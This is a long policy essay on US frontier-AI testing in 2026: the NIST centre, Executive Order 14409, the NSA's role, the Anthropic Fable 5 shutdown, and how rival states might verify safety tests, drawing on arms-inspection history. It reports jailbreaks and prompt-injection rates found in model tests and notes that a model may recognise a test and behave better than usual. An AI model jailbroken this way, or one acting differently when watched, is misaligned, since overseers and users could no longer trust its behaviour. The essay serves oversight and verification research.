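On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, including in classified environments. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. One stated aim was to help the government understand international competition in AI. The government had therefore changed the terms of testing, with the companies' agreement.

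The agreements are also the best example from 2026 of what moderate defenders of the agencies recommend. A civilian office signed them, led the tests and invited experts from the rest of government to take part. Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. But the only benefits mentioned in the announcement were that companies would improve their products and officials would learn what the models could do. It contained no promise to publish results.

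NIST also said that the commerce secretary had made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. Within a week, newspapers reported that White House officials wanted to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump settled part of that argument on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Much of the order concerns defending government and private computers against attacks that use AI. Section 3 contains its testing rules, and a general clause in section 5 affects how they work.

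| Clause | What it provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a), benchmark | A classified way to measure models' hacking abilities, with a threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop it, and consult NIST among others |
| 3(a), decision | A determination that a model is covered | The NSA's director, who consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the defence department |
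| 3(b)(i) | A way for developers to find out whether a model under development is covered | The developer chooses whether to ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | Government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it | The developer chooses whether to give it |
| 3(b)(iii) | Selection of the trusted partners | The developer and the government together |
| 3(c) | No authority under section 3 for compulsory licences or permits | Not applicable |
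| 5(a) | No change to the powers that agencies already have by law | Not applicable |

The Federal Register text is ambiguous on an important point, the role of the NSA's director. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" immediately follows one about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director decides where the threshold lies, which models pass it, or both.

The order gives the Commerce Department a weak role. Officials must consult the department, through NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but it is not among those the NSA's director consults on the decision itself. The order does not name the US centre, despite the centre's testing experience.

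The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the terms. The period also ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then spent another 30 testing with hospitals and banks, officials would have had the model for 60 days by its public release.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not count as a covered frontier model. This part of the order fits the critics' worry about a narrower range of risks well, since hacking is what the NSA knows best. But the NSA should not get the credit for this focus. Axios reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the first to raise the alarm about Mythos and helped to get the order finished. A finance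 minister has good reasons of his own to fear a model that can break into computers. The order also left the US centre free to keep testing for chemical and biological risks.

The Congressional Research Service also warned that a large developer could decline to take part, that the criteria for a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the danger. Companies that do take part may face detailed questions about how they built and trained their models, and the government would then hold sensitive information that spies would want to steal.

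In the order's opening section, Trump defended the approach as a way to handle new security problems across government without "overly burdensome regulation". Clause 3(c) is the main support for that defence, but it limits only what officials can do under section 3, and clause 5(a) leaves their other powers unchanged. These include the Commerce Department's power under older laws to restrict technology exports, which it used against an AI developer ten days later.

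### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government.

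This comes closer to what critics feared than anything else in the first half of the year, because worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons reportedly changed what the public could read. But Cairncross runs a White House policy office, not an intelligence agency, and the reporting does not show that the NSA or any other security agency asked for the halt. He may have shared the agencies' outlook, since his office had wanted the intelligence community to run a testing centre.

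Rivalry inside the government is another possible explanation. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. An office that publishes good reports is harder to sideline, so the centre's rivals would have had a motive to stop it from publishing, whatever they thought about biological weapons.

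Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Her answer defends dividing the work among agencies but doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing reports. The stated reason for the pause also became less convincing once officials finished the framework that the order required by the start of August. That month members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing them.

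Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's findings changed after it stopped publishing them. Staff who write only for officials may be more frank because they do not have to worry about embarrassing a company or helping an attacker. But they also lose the outside readers who would catch their mistakes.

### The directive against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June as a general-use version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations. A person close to the company said the government had known the release date and had not objected. Both models were offline by the night of 12 June.

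Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the decision to a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its cloud computing partner. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. By Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on 12 June to withdraw the models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. At about 5.30 p.m., a letter put both models under export controls.

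The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Amodei realised that the company would have to take the models offline altogether. When he told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official who said that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention, so Amazon's report came before any government test of the jailbreak. In the less than a day between Amazon's call and the 90-minute deadline, testers could have repeated a jailbreak, but they could hardly have worked out how much more dangerous it made Fable 5 than other models already on sale. The government has not published its tests, so outsiders cannot check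 what they added.

The technical dispute was mainly about that comparison with other models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government had greatly overreacted. The researchers had found software flaws by asking the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, which is a reason for some caution about her view. But other cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter, writing that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

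An administration official gave Axios a reasonable answer, which was that no other model was as capable as Mythos. The same jailbreak does more harm on a stronger model. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, which would make sure the government's own security systems were ready for it. Under that policy, a release date could depend on the readiness of the government's defences as well as on the danger to the public. This is a security interest, but it affected a model's release and not the result of a test.

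Much of the other evidence points to a quarrel between officials and Anthropic. "They screwed us," an official said of the company in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's findings and had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. The second complaint is odd, because the order made cooperation voluntary and the framework for cooperating did not yet exist. A person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

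The White House and Anthropic had also disagreed earlier over who could use Mythos. The White House said it had first threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The person close to Anthropic described the organisation as a global telecoms company and said Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any threat. If the White House's account is right, officials had a security concern about Anthropic before Amazon called, but the concern was about Anthropic's customers and did not come from testing a model.

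A White House official said that the dispute with the Pentagon was "completely unrelated" and that the government had no choice. Even if this is true, the bad feeling from February may have made what happened in June worse.

The testers became important once the models were offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. According to the US official, the US centre and the NSA judged the changes insufficient, and the company made more. The testers seem to have done their job, since they gave an unwelcome answer that led to a fix. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. The models returned on 1 July.

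Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the directive also cut off some of the NSA's analysts from the model. A US official said that the agency's red teams were among those who lost access. They had received the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for about 150 organisations. The NSA may have kept some earlier versions. But if the agency had steered the decision to get a powerful hacking tool for itself, it would probably have protected its own access first.

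The directive changed how other developers behaved. In early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while discussing its release with the government every day, and it released the model later that month. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the country now had a "de-facto licensing regime". Clause 3(c) of the order was still in force, but after Anthropic lost its best products in an evening, other companies had reason to consult the government before a release even without a licensing law.

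### A framework that only the companies can read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but would not describe the framework or name who had seen it. The next day officials went through the document with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part would receive the details. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

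The order classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework, which was to cover subjects including confidentiality, the protection of companies' intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. Knowing a few of those rules might help a thief, but it is hard to see how an attacker could benefit from learning how many days the government gets or how a company can dispute a decision. Much of the secrecy therefore probably goes beyond what security requires. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

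Semafor also reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not join a scheme they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's policy. He objects to officials' discretion, and his objection would be just as strong if no intelligence agency were involved. Allied governments could not find out whether they might count as trusted partners.

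In August the White House also told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One. A government mainly worried about misuse would have good reason to include models that anyone can download. The NSA seems unlikely to have sought the exclusion, since its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference later that month, "We want access to all the models." Industry is more likely to have influenced the decision. Staff from the chip company Nvidia attended the White House briefing, and its chief executive, a supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Such meetings are common, however, so this evidence is only suggestive.

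Kosiba did not explain what "access" meant. It could mean that the NSA uses a model through a company's ordinary service, runs a copy on government computers, or tests how well the model breaks into classified networks. In the first two cases the agency would be a customer, and in the third it would be testing the model's abilities. Kosiba spoke less than three months after the June order gave the agency's director the power to decide which models are covered, so the NSA may be a customer for the same models that it judges. He assured the public that people would always check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law. This protects Americans' privacy but does not address whether the NSA can fairly judge models it may also use.

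### Who the US centre answers to

In October the White House was planning to move three of the US centre's senior officials out of the Commerce Department and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Coordination may well have been poor, because two White House officials had been invited to help run a Commerce unit over the previous six months.

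In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, they still answered to the head of NIST, who was also the centre's acting director. An informal line of command is a problem in itself, because Congress can't easily find out who gave an unwritten instruction.

The critics in the Associated Press report feared that the White House would change or tone down findings to please the technology industry, and did not mention the intelligence agencies. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money from being closer to the president, which is plausible given how small its budget is. There is no public example of the White House altering a finding, but because the reports have stopped, there would be little chance of noticing one.

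The appointment of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy is more direct evidence that the security agencies gained influence. Clayton oversees the NSA. But Trump instructed him to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, which involves promoting the technology as much as protecting security. Clayton now speaks for the government on AI, and he is responsible both for agencies that want to use the best models and for the country's lead in making them. Both responsibilities would make bad test results for an American model unwelcome.

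Britain moved its institute closer to the head of government in the same year. In 2025, the UK institute and the US centre had each attacked several versions of Anthropic's safeguards and reported the weaknesses to the company. The UK institute had closer personal ties to intelligence, since its interim director came from GCHQ, yet it kept publishing cyber results through 2026 while the US centre stopped. Ties to an intelligence agency therefore do not by themselves prevent a tester from publishing. The current government's decisions probably matter more, although the British government has also had fewer public fights with the companies, and outsiders do not know what its institute left out.

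### The NSA's checks on unreleased models

The most important evidence about the NSA itself came on 6 December, when VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and thought it almost certainly helped to explain Trump's choice of Clayton.

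If this is right, a security agency has been influencing, out of public view, which models are released. That is much closer to what the critics feared than the ban on Anthropic or the changes of director. It is also hard to reconcile with clause 3(c). Officials could answer that a company that accepts advice has not been required to get a permit, but this becomes less convincing each time the advice is to keep a finished product off the market.

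VandeHei does not name the models the administration turned down or say how many there were, and the decisions were not necessarily the NSA's. Some may be cases already known, such as Fable 5. The NSA may have found a real danger in each model. VandeHei is not hostile to the arrangement, and called the government's handling of the related encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". It is unclear whether all the companies paused their encryption research, as officials had asked.

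Heidy Khlaaf and others had warned that defence partners would pass models too easily because they wanted to use them. The NSA instead seems to have slowed releases. Concern about attacks on American computers could explain this, but so could a desire to remain the only user of a new hacking tool for a few more months.

Congress's intelligence committees could find out whether security interests changed the testing. They could ask whether the NSA kept using models it had advised companies to hold back, and for what. They could also compare how long similarly capable models from different companies waited for an answer, to see whether developers favoured by the White House got one sooner. Both questions concern dates and uses, so the committees could publish brief findings without revealing how any model breaks into computers.

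## Whether rival states would believe an institute with such ties

If the US government told China that American frontier models gave no significant help with biological weapons, Chinese officials would know that American weapons scientists and intelligence officers might have helped to reach that finding. Congress's intelligence committees can summon the NSA's director and ask why the agency advised a company to hold back a model, but Chinese officials would have no way to question the Americans involved. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese assurance.

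### What a rival has to judge

Suppose two rival states promise each other that their AI models will not give help with weapons. When one state's institute tests a model and reports no violation, the other state has to decide whether the institute could have found a violation, whether it would have reported one, and whether anyone else can check.

Ties to security agencies make an institute better at finding violations. But they also give a rival state reason to doubt that the institute would report a violation, because an agency may want the model for its own use. The ties also make the institute's work harder for the rival to check, because the agencies bring secrets that the institute can't show to foreigners.

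A calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the rival initially thinks that a violation is as likely as not, and that a safe model always gets a clean report. A dangerous model gets a clean report only if the testers miss the danger or hide it. The first two columns of figures are invented for illustration, and the last is calculated from them.

| Testers, as the rival sees them | Chance of finding a violation | Chance of reporting what they find | Chance of a violation despite a clean report |
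|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons experts of doubtful honesty | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Less expert but honest civilians | 60% | 95% | 30% |
| Weapons experts whose work others can check | 90% | 95% | 13% |

The weapons experts are much better than the civilians at finding violations, but a report of no violations reassures the rival slightly less when it comes from them. Their skill helps only if the rival has a reason to believe them, and their own government may see little need to give the rival one because it already trusts them.

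A finding's credibility also depends on whom it favours. Western governments have little reason to invent bad news about Western companies, so Chinese officials could reasonably believe the UK institute's report that OpenAI's models had taken over the Zero Energy network. They would have more reason to doubt a report that found no problems with an American model, or serious problems with a Chinese one.

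### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. A special team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the nuclear work, but it had few weapons experts of its own and borrowed them from governments. Kelley (2023), who served as an American inspector, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that virtually all the Americans on the first nuclear inspections belonged to the US intelligence community, because they came from intelligence units of the Energy Department.

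The inspectors could hardly have managed without this help. In September 1991, the nuclear team raided offices that American intelligence had identified. About 90% of the raiders were American, and they left with two reports on Iraq's bomb programme that guided the inspections for years. Kelley thinks the team would almost certainly not have found Iraq's uranium enrichment plants by itself.

But American intelligence also used the inspections for its own purposes. At UNSCOM's request, it installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes of December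 1998.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report on another operation, in which American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing about the operation.

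Clinton administration officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because it used the same organisations to guard its weapons and its president. This is a fair defence of the radio interceptions, since anyone listening for news of the weapons would also have heard about the president's security, but it doesn't excuse the hidden antennas.

Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the start and would probably have called them spies anyway. But the accusation was partly true, and the reports of spying did the most damage among governments that had no weapons to hide. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. The UN secretary-general and two of UNSCOM's chairmen worried that the affair would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

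The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. Under the plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), most staff were to be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Governments could still supply intelligence through the chairman or a single office, but the flow had to be "one-way only". The Mail & Guardian counted 27 Americans in a team of 270 people from 44 countries. Only a quarter of the team came from UNSCOM.

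The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections 1991–1998* calls UNMOVIC a weaker body, partly because it could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. Kelley complains that the nuclear team received little useful intelligence in 2002, and that much of what it did receive was ten years old. He blames this more on Washington, where the experienced analysts had moved on to other work, than on the new rules.

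The nuclear team found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed almost all of the team's findings on this point. Better staffing rules had removed a good reason to distrust the inspectors, but a powerful government could still reject findings it did not like.

### The Salisbury poisoning

Russia has already disputed a finding by Dstl, the UK institute's defence partner. In March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter Yulia. Dstl's scientists identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed, and the British government blamed Russia.

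Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told a German broadcaster that Dstl's scientists had been "absolutely categorical". Two weeks later Dstl's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said they had identified the substance but not verified its precise source. KCUR's *U.K. Lab Says It Doesn't Know Nerve Agent's 'Precise Source'* (2018) reports that ministers had combined Dstl's finding with information from elsewhere. Channel 4's *Did Boris Johnson lie about Porton Down’s evidence against Russia* reports that the Foreign Office had also posted, and then deleted, a message saying Dstl had made clear the agent was "produced in Russia".

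The Russian embassy seized on the difference and called the British case a bluff. It also hinted that the poison had come from Dstl's own laboratory, an easy accusation to make against any laboratory that knows enough about nerve agents to identify one. Dstl had done its work well and described it accurately, but its finding lost credibility because politicians had overstated it.

Britain asked the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to check the identification. Its inspectors took blood from the Skripals and a police officer, and sampled the places where the poisoning might have happened. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes how the inspectors sealed the samples, split each one in front of a British expert and gave Britain a share. Two outside laboratories then analysed the environmental samples, and two others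 analysed the blood. The OPCW did not tell its member states which laboratories it had chosen, which made it harder for any government to pressure them.

The inspectors also asked for a share of the samples British officials had taken, so they could compare the results with Dstl's. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The summary does not identify who made or used it.

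Russia did not accept this. Two days after the summary came out, its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a chemical weapon he linked to NATO countries (PBS, *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample to check that the outside laboratories would notice it. Two laboratories reported the ingredient, as they were meant to.

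The explanation was convincing, but outsiders had to take part of it on trust. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, and it refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. The next day, The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog’s Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reported that the Russian foreign ministry was still sceptical.

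Other governments were the more realistic audience. On 4 April Russia had asked the OPCW's executive council for a joint British-Russian investigation. Six members voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018) reports that China was one of the six. The vote came before the laboratory results, so it doesn't show how many governments the results persuaded. But the 17 abstentions suggest that many governments did not want to back either side, and an independent check can do the most to persuade governments like these.

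### Libya's weapon drawings

The bomb design that Libya revealed in December 2003 came from Pakistan. IAEA members agreed that two inspectors with security clearances could examine the drawings. The inspectors were Kelley and a French weapons engineer. They had one day with the drawings to work out what equipment Libya would have needed. They then visited about 20 sites to look for it, and largely accepted Libya's claim that it had not started building a weapon.

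The IAEA still owns the drawings but had no safe place to keep them, so they went to secure stores in Britain and the United States. Secrecy also limited what the two inspectors could report. They could neither confirm nor deny that the drawings were accurate, so they wrote only that the design was consistent with a nuclear weapon and that the IAEA could not judge whether it would work.

Other governments therefore had to rely on the word of two people, but the circumstances were favourable. Libya was cooperating because it wanted sanctions lifted. The inspectors came from countries that had disagreed bitterly about the invasion of Iraq, so nobody could easily dismiss them as agents of a single policy. The job was also small. Kelley estimates that the weapons inspections in Libya took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with about 3,000 for the nuclear inspections in Iraq between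 1991 and 1995.

France and the United States are still allies, and a state that distrusted both would have had little else to rely on. Kelley thinks future inspections may need a standby group of experts cleared to see weapons information, recruited from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. These include China and Russia, so a team could contain experts from both sides of a dispute. He also regrets that the IAEA published no clear final report on Libya, which left room for speculation.

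### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear disarmament creates a similar difficulty. If a state agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to confirm that it is real. But if they examine it closely, they could learn how to build one, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to prevent.

Britain and Norway worked on this problem together from 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons on checking that a warhead has been dismantled. In their main exercise, in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norwegians played the state with the warhead and the British played the inspectors, with an ordinary radioactive source in place of weapons material. This let each side learn what the other would worry about without anyone having to show a real weapon.

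They also built an information barrier, a closed box between a radiation detector and the inspectors. The detector measures what is in a sealed container, and electronics in the box compare the reading with criteria both sides agreed on. The box shows only a green or red light. Mykkeltveit (2012) describes how inspectors could use such a device to check whether a container holds an item covered by a treaty without learning the host's secrets.

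The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar equipment between 1996 and 2002. Their criteria included whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons quality and whether there was more than an agreed amount of it. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

Both sides must also trust the box. The host may fear that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One answer is to build ten identical boxes and have the inspectors use one, chosen at random, and take the other nine apart. The inspectors would catch a host that rigged several boxes, and a host that rigged just one would have only a one in ten chance of it being used.

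Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector, even with a trustworthy box, can be sure that an object is a warhead and not a dummy. A lump of plutonium of the right quality and size would turn the light green even if it had never been part of a weapon. The box can show that an object meets the criteria, but people must choose criteria that a fake would fail.

### The American tests of DeepSeek's models

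At the end of September 2025, the US centre, then called CAISI, published its best-known test of a rival's AI, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

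The centre's other measurements included the cost of using the models and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. Senator Ted Budd's office later praised the centre for publicly comparing the abilities of leading Chinese and American models, and linked this work to American leadership in AI.

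The centre may well have done the tests properly, but a Chinese official would have good grounds for suspicion. An American trade department, under a mandate to assess adversaries' AI, had found fault with a Chinese competitor, and the department's head had used the findings to promote American products. The centre would have had much the same difficulty convincing Beijing even if it had no ties to the NSA or the weapons laboratories.

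DeepSeek's models are open-weight, however, so outsiders can try the same jailbreak on them. A laboratory in Singapore or Shanghai could therefore check much of the American report, though not all of it, because the centre kept some of its tests private.

The comparison is also open to argument. The centre ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. In a *Nature* paper two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had rated the safety of their R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 OpenAI model, and as much better with the filters on. People who use DeepSeek's own service might therefore get more protection than the centre found. But anyone who downloads the model gets no filters, so the centre had a good reason to test it without them.

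The Chinese government has responded to criticism of DeepSeek mostly by questioning the critics' motives. When several countries restricted the company's service in early 2025, the foreign ministry objected to overstretching the concept of national security and politicising technology. It also said that China never asks companies to collect data illegally. China is likely to respond similarly if a rival government publishes a test of how easily a model can be jailbroken, even though such a response wouldn't address the result.

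Chinese testers can't easily do the same with the best American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and keep the weights of their leading models secret. The US centre also stopped publishing its reports in June 2026, so foreign experts can no longer even criticise its methods and scores.

### Joint tests between institutes

Some institutes already test models together. An international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia were not founding members.

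The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, which tested a version of Meta's Llama model. They compared how each institute measured general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages, and found that small differences in method could change a model's score. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. This was useful groundwork, because two states that disagree about a model need to know whether their results differ because of the model or because of how they tested it.

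The exercises used open subjects, so they did not show how countries could share a secret weapons test. The British and American institutes have worked together more closely, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology and hacking before release. But the two countries also share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so Beijing would probably treat their joint result as one opinion. Singapore or Kenya would be a more persuasive partner, since both have good relations with China as well as the West.

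Chinese officials seem to have said less about the Western institutes than about the agencies that help them. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. Trump's June 2026 order made the NSA one of the three agencies that set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Whether or not the accusation is true, Beijing is unlikely to accept the NSA's judgement on whether a model is dangerous.

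Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued at an event before the Paris summit in February 2025 that open models give people a better chance of finding and fixing problems. She also said that the secrecy of the large American companies makes people nervous. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, replied that criminals can misuse an open model too, but agreed that its faults are easier to spot.

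Scientists from both sides have been more willing to cooperate than their governments. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, a group that included Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called for research on ways for states to verify AI safety claims, including each other's. They hoped methods both sides trusted would make agreements possible despite wider tensions.

### The same doubts about China

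American officials could raise all these objections to Chinese testers. China's counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in February 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of its members are state institutions, and Chinese law requires every organisation to support the country's intelligence work.

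China's rules on software flaws create a conflict much like the NSA's. Since 2021 Chinese companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to share details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese institute tested an American model's hacking ability and the model found a new flaw, American officials would expect the Chinese state to learn about it before the public did.

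They might also doubt that China was looking for the same dangers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says China's 2023 rules for generative AI concentrate on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and give less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. A model could pass a strict test for forbidden political content and still give good instructions for making a virus.

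### What could carry over to AI

Testers could do something close to the OPCW's sample splitting, because a model's weights are a file of numbers that is easy to copy perfectly. They can also compute a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so two laboratories with matching fingerprints would know that they had tested the same model. But a company that gave its weights to a foreign laboratory would be giving away its product. Foreign testers would probably have to work on computers controlled by the developer or a neutral country, and it would be hard to keep the testers' identities secret as the OPCW does.

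The OPCW's control sample could be even more useful. A neutral body could secretly train one of several models in a harmless skill, such as making a particular medicine, that stands in for a dangerous one, then send all the models to the American, British and Chinese testers. If an institute failed to pick out the trained model, that would show that its clean reports meant little. The OPCW runs regular proficiency tests for its laboratories, and an AI version would let rivals judge each other's competence without seeing any weapons secrets.

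Shared test questions would make results easy to compare but would also make cheating easier. A government that had the questions could pass them to its developers, who could train a model to refuse only those. Testers could reduce this risk by writing new questions for each round, with each side contributing half and handing them over only when the test began. This would work best for chemistry, biology and hacking tasks that are harmless in themselves, because few weapons scientists would get permission to give a rival their best questions.

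Joint teams could borrow UNMOVIC's rules. Staff would work for the team, not the government that trained them, and intelligence agencies could suggest what to look for but would receive nothing back. The present American arrangement is close to the opposite, since the NSA helps to judge models it may also use. A team that included a British and a Chinese weapons scientist would be more convincing than the pair who went to Libya, but each might have to keep secrets from the other. They could agree that an answer was dangerous without telling each other how they knew.

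An AI test could also copy the information barrier. Each side's experts would load their secret questions and marking rules into a sealed computer, the other side would load its model, and the computer would output only a pass or a fail. Both sides would then watch the computer's memory being destroyed. The model's owner would have to believe that the machine could not leak the weights, and the experts that it could not leak the questions. A machine powerful enough to run a frontier model is far more complicated than a radiation detector with two lights, and nobody has shown that rival states would trust one.

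Persbo and Bjorningstad's dummy problem would also arise here. A state could load easy questions into the machine to make its own model pass, just as it could present a fake warhead. Spot checks would help. Before the test, the institute could publish a digital fingerprint of each of its 200 questions, so that it could not swap any later. Afterwards, the rival could choose ten at random for the institute to reveal and retire. If 40 of the 200 were worthless, the ten would have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

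Even ten questions on nuclear weapon design or the most dangerous biology would be too many to reveal. A rival's experts would have to see them in a secure room, if at all.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A model can change within hours of its test, whereas a sealed sample of nerve agent will give much the same result a month later. The model's developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or remove a filter, and users can learn to get more out of it. A digital fingerprint can prove which file the testers examined, but not which file a company is running for its customers or what the company has built around it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

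Open-weight models are the extreme case. Özcan and her co-authors write that they have "no undo button". Once people have downloaded a model, they can cheaply train it on new data to weaken its safeguards, and users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms don't help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

This creates a trade-off for any agreement between states. A rival can easily check an open-weight model, but the government that allowed its release can't promise what the model will do later. Governments have much more control over closed models on a company's own computers, which rivals can hardly check. A state could at least promise to test every open-weight model for weapons help before its release, and a rival could then verify that the published file matched the fingerprint of the tested one.

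AI models are also easier to copy than warheads. Inspectors can count warheads, and a state that dismantles one has one fewer. The material for another is expensive and hard to hide. A company that deletes a dangerous model may still have a copy on another disk, and a thief may have one too, so nobody can count the copies with much confidence.

Testers would also have little time, because AI companies replace their best models within months. Nuclear verification can take much longer. The IAEA first concluded in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, nearly two decades after the country had dismantled its weapons. Rival states would have to agree on the testers, machines and rules in advance, because a dispute about any of them could easily continue after the model had been replaced.

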